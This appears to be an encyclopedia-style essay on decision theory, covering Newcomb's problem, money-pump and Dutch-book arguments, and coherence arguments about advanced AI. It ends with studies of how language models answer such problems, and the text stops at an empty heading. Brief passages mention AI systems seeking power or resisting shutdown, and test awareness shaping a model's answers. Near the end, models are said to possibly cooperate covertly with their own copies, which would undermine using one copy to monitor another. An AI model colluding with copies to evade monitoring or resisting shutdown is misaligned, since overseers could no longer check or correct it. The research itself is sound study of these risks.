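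Meacham and Weisberg argue that the evidence is against the view that people's preferences reveal their beliefs and desires. Some people drive three miles further to save ten cents a gallon, even though the extra petrol costs more than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have also found that people regularly choose gambles that are stochastically dominated, meaning that another gamble on offer gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance of reaching some.

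We could still describe the shopper as a maximizer by saying that she enjoys a bargain on groceries more than one on computers. But if we count every habit, impulse and temptation as part of utility, then, as Meacham and Weisberg put it, utility is only what remains of preference once we take belief away. The claim that people maximize it becomes trivial. We also can't criticize a dieter who gives in to a craving in the usual way, by saying that he isn't doing what he most wants overall.

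Alternatively, a theorist could stipulate that "degrees of belief" and "utilities" mean whatever functions the theorem yields. But then an agent can't use the rule to decide what to do. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that maximizing expected utility becomes a "conceptual necessity" rather than a requirement she could fail to meet. She maximizes automatically if her preferences satisfy the axioms, and otherwise has no probabilities or utilities to calculate with. We might use some of her preferences to find P and u and then correct the others, but the theorem doesn't determine which preferences should be the standard.

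The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what this stipulation leaves out. Someone is 40% confident that a coin will land heads, based on the many tosses she has seen. But bets confuse her, and she bets as if heads were 60% likely. If her utility is linear in money, she will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, though given her actual confidence it is worth only $40. Her preferences satisfy the axioms, so under the stipulated meaning she is maximizing expected utility, even though she can overpay by her own estimate of the odds.

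The philosopher David Christensen tried to save the argument by making the link between belief and preference a requirement of rationality: an ideally rational agent would rather stake a prize on A than on B exactly when she is more confident of A. This rules out the confused bettor and Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs. But staking a prize on the likelier event is already a simple case of maximizing expected utility, so the argument now assumes part of what it is meant to prove. The principle also concerns only the order of her confidence, so it can't rule out Zynda's b, which puts events in the same order as P.

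Christensen's principle also requires the bet to be independent of the event. The two-boxer who would rather have $10,000 staked on her taking one box than on a fair coin isn't irrational, and she isn't more confident that she will take one box than that she would win the coin toss.

### Using the theorems only to measure

One can stop using the theorems to justify maximizing expected utility and still use them as methods of measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have seldom distinguished justifying claims about rational belief from measuring how strongly someone believes something. Bradley reads Ramsey's theorem as a solution to the measurement problem. Ramsey didn't work out every detail, and compared doing so to "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

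The Stanford entry also recommends this use. It treats probabilities and utilities as rational degrees of belief and desire, which exist even when we can't infer them from preferences. We might instead infer them from their causes, such as what someone knows about objective chances. The rule of maximizing expected utility then has its ordinary meaning, and the confused bettor violates it. But the rule has to be justified in some other way, such as by general principles about how to evaluate options.

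To infer an agent's probabilities from her preferences, we have to know which formula she uses, just as we have to know how mercury expands to read a temperature from a thermometer. Suppose she would pay $90 for a $100 bet on "box full" when it comes with one-boxing, but only $10 when it comes with two-boxing. If we assume she uses Savage's formula, no probability of "full" fits both prices. If we assume she uses the evidential formula, we can infer conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Her preferences can't confirm that she uses Savage's formula even if they satisfy all of his axioms, because, as Baccelli showed, someone can satisfy them while believing that her acts influence the states.

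### Starting from probabilities and utilities

Easwaran reverses the usual order. An agent already has probabilities and utilities, and the theory derives what she ought to prefer from them.

One familiar argument for maximizing expected utility appeals to the long run. By the laws of large numbers, the total utility from a long series of independent gambles will very probably be close to the sum of their expected utilities. So a person who keeps choosing the option with the highest expected utility will very probably end up better off. Easwaran objects that a good series can contain bad individual choices. And in any finite series, a good total is only probable, so we need a reason to prefer a high probability of doing well to, for example, a guarantee of avoiding the worst. The reason can't be that people should always choose whatever will very probably turn out better. A gamble with a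 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 will very probably turn out better than refusing it, but its expected utility is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01.

Easwaran instead starts with a very restricted dominance principle, which identifies some acts that an agent ought to prefer to others. Easwaran then adds cases where she ought to be indifferent, and combines the two kinds of judgment. If she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C.

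A fair coin toss shows how such a construction can work. Let act A have utility 10 on heads and 2 on tails, and let act B have utility 5 either way. Neither dominates the other. But suppose an agent should be indifferent to moving utility between equally probable events. Moving 4 units from heads to tails turns A into an act with utility 6 either way, so she should be indifferent between A and this new act. The new act dominates B, so she should prefer A to B. This agrees with their expected utilities, which are 6 for A and 5 for B.

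Each new indifference must be compatible with the preferences already derived, so that later steps never reverse earlier ones. Savage assumes that preferences are transitive, whereas Easwaran proves that the preferences the theory requires are consistent. With some natural assumptions, the theory yields every preference that expected utility calculations do. It also yields preferences in some cases where those calculations give no answer, such as when two options both have infinite value.

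The coin example depends largely on the principle that moving utility between equally probable events makes no difference. Someone who dislikes risk will reject this principle, because under it an even chance of 10 or 2 is exactly as good as a certain 6. Easwaran considers it an advantage that a theorist who accepts the common preferences in Allais's example can replace one step without rebuilding the whole theory. He doesn't claim to have a sufficient argument against the orthodox approach.

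Taking probabilities as given doesn't settle what to do when acts and states are correlated. If we apply dominance to the states "box full" and "box empty" in Newcomb's problem, the theory requires two-boxing at the first step, but an evidential theorist will reject those states before the construction begins.

Joyce's general theorem leaves the same choice open, since a consistent one-boxer and a consistent two-boxer can both satisfy its axioms. Showing that one of their formulas is the rational one therefore requires a further argument.

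### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

One-boxers usually point out that they end up richer, and two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case worse than a missed reward, where a causal decision theorist pays for a money-losing deal she could have declined.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do, and put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not take. Both of them think the prediction is 75% likely to be right. For now, the buyer has no coin or other random device. Her net payoffs are:

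| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box she buys holds money only if the seller didn't predict that she would buy it. Given that she buys it, the probability of this is 0.25. So on average she gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

As in Newcomb's problem, the seller's accuracy has to hold for the choice in question. He must be right 75% of the time about people who buy a box, not just on average across buyers and people who walk away.

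A causal theorist uses unconditional probabilities instead. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding money. Buying that box has an expected value of at least

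0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and she buys it. An evidential theorist compares −$0.25 with nothing and declines.

The calculation works for any single probability function over the three predictions. So if the predictions are the states and utility is measured in money, Savage's axioms rule out preferring to buy neither box. The evidential theorist who buys neither violates these axioms, though she can satisfy Bolker's.

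The buyer's preferences are unstable, like those of the agent in Death in Damascus. Suppose the seller always predicts that she will buy one box or the other. If she is equally likely to take either, each is worth $0.50 to her. If she becomes certain that she will take box 1, that box is worth −$0.25 to her and box 2 is worth $1.25. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that she made a bad purchase.

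Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel the sale if she pays him $0.20. She knows she will buy a box on Tuesday unless she cancels, and she can't commit in advance to refusing. She now sees her Tuesday purchase as an outside observer would, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and this one doesn't require a perfect predictor.

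### How causal decision theorists can reply

They might deny that anyone could predict them well enough. But the seller needs very little accuracy, because he can change the prize. If he is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes, the buyer expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but on average she loses $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055. People do seem to be this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents by October 2020, and had won 61% more often than it had lost. Someone who knew the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

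If the seller can't predict a coin toss, a buyer who lets the coin choose between the boxes gains at least $0.50 on average, because the box she buys holds money at least half the time. But causal decision theory never requires her to prefer tossing the coin to buying the box that currently looks better. And if the seller can see whether she tosses it, and empties both boxes if she does, tossing causes a loss of $1. A causal theorist then won't toss the coin, and she loses money by choosing a box herself. Requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either. Without a random device, none of her three options is ratifiable. Even buying nothing isn't, because if she were certain that she would buy nothing, both boxes would probably be full.

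Ranking policies in advance would prevent the certain loss. On Monday, the policy of refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20, and a causal theorist who sticks to the best policy will refuse both. Ranking policies doesn't help when there is only one decision, since she has no earlier time at which to choose a policy. It also makes her choices depend on irrelevant history. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the being examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box on Saturday, but only because she had to decide about the peppermint.

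She could keep two-boxing and avoid the loss by using several probability functions. Suppose one makes box 1 75% likely to be empty, another makes box 2 75% likely to be empty, and she evaluates each option by the function that gives it the lowest expected value. Each purchase is then worth −$0.25, so she declines both. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under every function, so she still takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a promising modification. But as we just saw, no single probability function allows her to decline, so she has to give up the representation that Savage's theorem provides.

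Finally, a causal theorist can defend the purchase. At least one box always holds $3, so anyone who declines misses a purchase that would have made $2. She can say that the average of −$0.25 describes how buyers do when the seller has predicted them, and that it doesn't show that declining would have been the best response to the boxes in front of her. This defense is less persuasive than the same argument in Newcomb's problem, where she knows which act would pay more. Here she knows only that at least one of the purchases would pay more than declining, and she should expect whichever box she chooses to be empty.

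The loss on Monday is also harder to explain than her change of mind about Newcomb's problem. She changes her mind there because she loses her influence over the prediction. In the box sale, the seller made his prediction before either decision, so her influence over it is the same on both days, but she treats the same purchase as evidence on Monday and not on Tuesday. A causal theorist who holds that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational can accept this, and say that paying $0.20 is a sensible precaution against what the agent will do on Tuesday.

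Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept Dutch books as arguments for maximizing expected utility and then ignore this one. But they concede that evidential theorists are dynamically inconsistent when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, since before seeing the contents they would pay to commit themselves to taking one box. So the box sale counts against the causal formula but doesn't show that the evidential one is right.

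### The expectation of actual value

Bacon (2022) uses the meaning of "expected" to argue for causal decision theory. An expected value is a probability-weighted average of some quantity whose true value the agent may not know. For expected utility, Bacon proposes that this quantity is an act's actual value, which is roughly how good the outcome would be if the agent performed the act. In Newcomb's problem, the actual value of each act is what it would pay given what the opaque box contains. Weighting these payoffs by the unconditional probabilities that the box is full or empty gives Stalnaker's causal formula, which favours taking both boxes.

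Bacon shows that no quantity plays this role in Jeffrey's theory. To see why, suppose that X is a quantity that depends only on how the world is, and that the desirability of taking one box is always the expected value of X. If someone is certain that she takes one box and it is full, one-boxing has a desirability of 1,000,000 for her, so X must be 1,000,000 in that case. Similarly, X is 0 if she takes one box and it is empty. Let x be the value of X if she takes both and the box is empty.

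Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 each to "one box and full" and "both boxes and empty". Given that she takes one box, the box is certain to be full, so taking one box has a desirability of 1,000,000. For the expected value of X to equal this, we need 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5x = 1,000,000, so x must be 1,000,000. Now suppose another agent assigns probability 0.5 each to "one box and empty" and "both boxes and empty". For her, taking one box has a desirability of 0, so we need 0.5 × 0 + 0.5x = 0. That requires x to be 0, so no single value of x works for both agents.

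The argument assumes that rational choice should maximize the expectation of a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. An evidential theorist can reject this and say that she is averaging over the ways her act might turn out if she performs it. The argument also requires facts about what each act would bring about, and Lewis doubted that there are such facts for things like untossed coins. Like imaging, the argument yields two-boxing only if we hold fixed the contents of the box, and not the accuracy of the prediction, when we ask what would happen.

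### The value of free information

Nielsen defends the causal theory on different grounds in *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024), showing that no other decision theory respects the value of information. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she decides.

Let E stand for the possible results of the observation, and let U(A, E) be the expected utility of act A given E. If she chooses without looking, the best she can expect is the highest value, over all acts A, of

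Σ P(E) · U(A, E)

If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result, so she expects

Σ P(E) · (the highest U(A, E) for any A)

The second figure is at least as large, because after every result she could still do what she would have done without looking. The proof uses the same weight P(E) for every act, but the evidential formula uses P(E | A), which varies with the act, and the second figure can then be smaller.

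Suppose an evidential theorist could look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, and currently thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. She expects 900,000 from one-boxing without looking. If she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She now thinks the box is full with probability 0.5, so she expects 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 from looking, and would rather not look. A causal theorist expects 501,000 whether or not she looks.

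The size of this gap depends on the agent's probabilities for her own choices. If she were certain that she would take one box without looking, and looking were no evidence about the contents, she would think the box 90% likely to be full whether or not she looked. Looking would then be worth 901,000, and she should look. But if the being foresees that she will look and then take both boxes, looking is evidence that the box is empty and is worth only 101,000.

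Causal theorists also reject free information in some cases where looking is evidence about the states. Suppose an agent can accept a bet that wins 10 if S is true and loses 15 if it is false. She thinks S is 50% likely, so accepting is worth −2.5 and she plans to refuse. She can't influence S, but looking at some free evidence would be a sign of S, and would raise her probability to 90% whatever the evidence showed. Accepting would then seem to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, so she would accept. The causal formula uses her present probability of 50%, by which looking leads to an expected loss of 2.5, so she should not look. In causal theory, free information is therefore guaranteed to be worth having only if looking is probabilistically independent of the states.

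In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells raises a related problem for evidential theorists. A student doesn't want to study for a test, but she should, because she cares about passing and expects to pass only if she studies. Wells thinks she can't do anything to make it so that she shouldn't study, but shows that under evidential decision theory she sometimes can, and sometimes ought to.

Other philosophers doubt that rational agents must always accept free information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good assumes the agent is certain she will update her beliefs by conditioning on what she learns. If she thinks she might update differently, she may be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence, even when nobody has predicted her choice.

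In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false, and replace its advice with the principle that an agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it makes her act depend on the answer. An evidential theorist who looked into the opaque box would take both boxes whether it was full or empty, so by this principle she has no reason to look.

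## Coherence arguments about advanced AI whose choices are predicted or copied

Some writers on AI safety use representation theorems to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Through coherence arguments, they try to show that such a system will behave like an expected utility maximizer because otherwise it would pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated, in their sense, if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

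### From avoiding waste to maximizing expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a self-improving AI would remove its "vulnerabilities", meaning preferences that make it lose resources without benefit. For example, an agent might pay a cent to flip a switch and then another cent to flip it back. Omohundro concluded that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-originator of functional decision theory, cites a family of theorems that each connect avoiding a kind of self-defeating behaviour with part of expected utility theory. He thinks no rival theory has comparable support.

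The argument's first premise is that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximizing expected utility. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies. If both are true, we can represent such systems as maximizing expected utility. Many authors add that systems of this kind are likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

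In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the theorems people cite supports the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker all derive an expected utility representation from axioms, but their theorems don't cover what an agent loses by violating those axioms. Cox's theorem, which is also often cited, shows only that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions behave like probabilities. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences.

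The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability function that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Suppose there are two circumstances and three policies with these utilities:

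| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a fair coin to choose between X and Y has an expected utility of 2 in each circumstance, so it dominates Z. Whatever the probabilities of the circumstances, at least one of X and Y has an expected utility of at least 2, so Z never has the highest expected utility. But we can fill in the table only if the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so the theorem applies only to such agents.

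### Preferences with gaps

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. She may be indifferent, or she may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. To find out which, we can add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar. If she still has no preference, she has a gap, and no single utility function can represent her preferences. The fact that she will pick one if she has to doesn't show that her preferences are complete.

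The usual argument against gaps is a money pump. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, and that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This policy protects her from every such pump without making her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

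In reply, one critic offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose that for any two situations there is an amount an agent would pay to move from the first to the second, with a negative amount meaning that someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose too that no series of moves takes it back to where it started with less money. If it would pay $1 to move from a to b and $1 to move from b to c, it must then demand at least $2 to move from c back to a, or it would lose money on the full circle. So the absence of money pumps implies a constraint on preferences.

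Thornley accepts this theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes a price for every move, which already excludes gaps. The critic agreed that completeness is what excludes them and said that people had made the same point before in other words. By the end of the exchange they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake. The critic also thinks that an argument for AI risk needs a reason besides coherence to expect AI systems to pursue goals, and finds some such reasons plausible.

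The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if Thornley is right about preference gaps, those arguments don't apply to an AI system that has such gaps.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose that an AI system has no gaps and is coherent in every way its designers could want. It faces a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and it thinks that the copies will make the same choice 90% of the time, whichever choice it makes. Its payoffs are:

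| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The evidential formula gives

cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

For the causal formula, let r be the probability that the other copy cooperates. This choice has no effect on r, so

cooperate: 3r

defect: 5r + (1 − r) = 3r + (1 + r)

and defecting is better by between 1 and 2 points.

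In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, an evidential system cooperates and a causal system defects, yet each can satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem. The causal system satisfies Savage's axioms if the states are the other copy's possible choices. The evidential system satisfies Bolker's, and it can also satisfy Savage's if the states are "the choices match" and "the choices differ". So even if the coherence argument is sound, we can't use it alone to predict whether the copies will cooperate.

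Requiring the system to avoid dominated strategies doesn't settle whether it should cooperate with its copy. Cooperating, like one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, is dominated if the states are what the other copy does, but not if they are "match" and "differ". The complete class theorem also compares policies circumstance by circumstance, so someone has to decide what the circumstances are before applying it. Asking which system others can exploit doesn't settle the matter either, because a predictor can take money from a causal theorist by selling her boxes, and an evidential theorist will sometimes pay to avoid free information.

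The 90% needs care as well. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies with the same weights and the same prompt may still choose differently. Suppose each copy cooperates with the same probability p, but they make separate random draws. If the system thinks p is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05, its own cooperation is good evidence that p is 0.95. The probability that the other copy cooperates, given that it does, is then

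0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

But if it knows that p is 0.05, its choice is no longer evidence about the other's, even though the copies still match 90.5% of the time because they nearly always both defect. Cooperating is then worth 0.15 and defecting 1.2, even on the evidential formula. If it knows that p is 0.95, cooperating is worth 2.85 and defecting 4.8. This is the tickle defence again, with p in place of the tickle. An engineer therefore can't determine from the rate at which two systems agree whether their choices are correlated in the sense that matters to an evidential theorist.

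If the system could instead set p for both copies at once, each copy's expected score would be 1 + 3p − p² points, which rises from 1 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1, so the system would choose always to cooperate. Someone who ranks policies, or who designs the system, would evaluate the choice this way.

### When the agent is part of its environment

Both formulas assume a table showing what the system gets for each action it might take. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question whether a real AI system could always construct one. They compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which turns his button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him "dualistic". Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying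 to improve. She is smaller than it and made of the same parts, and her own choice is a fact about it. It may also contain copies of her.

An AI that knows its own source code well enough may be able to work out what it will do. The "five-and-ten problem" shows how this can make evidential expected utility undefined. Suppose the AI wants only money, can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, so the conditional probability of any result given that it takes the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined. The evidential formula therefore can't assign a value to the option the AI rejects.

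A program that chooses by searching for proofs can take a $5 bill when it could have taken a $10 bill. Suppose the program looks for proofs about what it would get by taking each bill. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If there is a proof of P, the program finds it given enough time and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic an if–then statement counts as true when its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

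Leaving the agent slightly unsure what she will do would make the probabilities conditional on each action defined, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it would not make them sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. Given that she goes right, she is probably malfunctioning, so going right looks terrible however good the path is.

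Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each act at random, so that she learns its consequences. But a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read her code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that would happen only as a rare random experiment, but won't hire an agent who steals as a matter of policy. An agent who learned only from her experiments would wrongly conclude that she does better by stealing.

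Updateless decision theory handles several of these predictor problems. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that it requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation, whereas an agent smaller than her environment will keep thinking of new possibilities.

### Subjective naturalism

In 2025 a group of philosophers proposed that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory suits such agents better than Savage's. Their approach, which they call "subjective naturalism", has two requirements. "Richness" means that the theory should cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about herself such as "I will pick up the pen". "Austerity" means that it shouldn't make her rank anything she is certain can't happen.

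Savage's theory gives an agent no probabilities for its own acts and requires it to rank acts that nobody could perform. In Jeffrey's theory, an AI system can assign probabilities to "I cooperate", "my copy cooperates" and "we match", because all three are ordinary propositions, and it can leave any proposition it regards as impossible out of its preference ranking.

The proposal concerns only how to represent an agent's beliefs and desires, not the rule she uses to choose. Its proponents say that evidential and causal decision theorists can both work within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, so the proposal doesn't settle what the copies should do. Its proponents also don't claim to have solved every problem of embedded agency, and one of them thinks the framework needs more structure to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something.

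Some of Emmy's difficulties remain under this proposal. If she is certain that she will take the $10, austerity removes "I take the $5" from the algebra, and she again has no value for the option she rejects. The laws of probability also give every logical truth a probability of 1, so if her choice follows logically from her source code and she knows the code, she must be certain of her choice before she deliberates. She must also rank everything in Bolker's infinite algebra, which is demanding for an agent too small to model her own environment in detail.

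### What language models recommend

Coherence doesn't determine how an AI system will treat correlated choices, so researchers have started asking the systems about them. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, and 130 about the model's own attitude, such as whether it would take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right.

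In the 2024 study, models that did better on the first group of questions also tended to favour evidential answers in the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Agreement with the evidential theory also rose when the models used more computation per question. The models now understand the theories well, with Fable 5 answering 98% of the first group correctly (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

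A thesis from the University of Latvia, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, reports 84% support for evidential answers across 5,760 responses from 15 models to 64 problems. But the models answered 93.8% of the questions about the evidential theory correctly and only 48.7% of those about the causal theory. Some of that support may therefore come from mistakes about what the causal theory recommends, though this explanation is much less plausible for Fable 5.

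A model can also give evidential answers without reasoning evidentially, because functional decision theory usually recommends the same acts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mentioned functional decision theory in most transcripts when working at maximum effort. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the recommendation matched the evidential answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory instead, and it followed functional decision theory in 10.

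In one of those cases, "XOR blackmail", Mythos 5 refused to pay the blackmailer. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If the probability of a scandal is, say, 1%, a policy of refusing costs 0.01 × 150 = $1.5 million on average. A policy of paying costs another 0.99 × 100 = $99 million, because the letter then arrives whenever there is no scandal.

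But in the same transcript, the model recognized the problem from the paper that introduced functional decision theory and noted that "the expected answer" was no. Anthropic warns that awareness of being tested may have influenced such answers. The dataset also wasn't designed to distinguish these theories. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, the dataset includes only a few problems where evidential and updateless theories disagree, and very few that resemble the smoker's.

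Small changes to a problem can reveal more than the standard version. In an informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, seven leading models all took one box. The test then reduced the million dollars to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential values are now

one box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

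so both theories recommend taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok got roughly the same two figures and still took one box, which neither formula supports. The test used a few prompts per model and asked for "personal" answers, which may have affected the results. But it does suggest that some models have learned that one-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem without applying the reasoning that usually supports it. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a similar test from June 2025, mentions pilot results in which models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

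### What they do when they play

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions per setting. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they did, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%.

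The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, but fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

A similarity score doesn't tell a model what happens when the players don't match. Most often, the models that calculated took the score as the probability that the other player would do the same as they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used above, and a score of b, the two assumptions give:

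| | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise it defects | 3b | 1 | b is above 1/3 |
| Otherwise it does the opposite | 3b | b + 5(1 − b) | b is above 5/7 |

So two evidential reasoners could read the same score of 50% and choose differently.

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for similar players. Each considers switching strategies, given that the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay put. Suppose both cooperate, and one considers defecting with a small probability d. She gains about 2d, because defecting pays 5 instead of 3, and loses about 3bd, because the other may switch too and leave her with 0. Cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least 2/3. By the same method, mutual defection is stable only if b is at most 1/4. If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, the players choose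 whatever is best when both do it.

The models' behaviour fits this theory only loosely. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were only random noise. An evidential theorist would need a reason to think her choice was correlated with the other player's, which random noise doesn't provide.

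Training can also change which decision theory a model favours. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

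This scoring favours defection even though every player is a copy. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. The gap is the same for any mix of cooperators and defectors. Each response is scored against choices that are already fixed, which is how a causal decision theorist treats the other players' choices.

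After 70 steps of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting so that they could observe the effect with few resources. They think it unlikely that companies train models on such games directly, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents.

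Other learning methods can have the same effect. Algorithms that estimate the value of each act from experience can settle only on ratifiable policies, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. In problems like Death in Damascus, some of these algorithms may never settle on a policy.

Developers have reasons to care which decision theory a model favours. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards evidential decision theory might cooperate with their own copies without communicating. This could make it risky to use one copy to monitor another, though it might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with such models.

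### How consistent their preferences are

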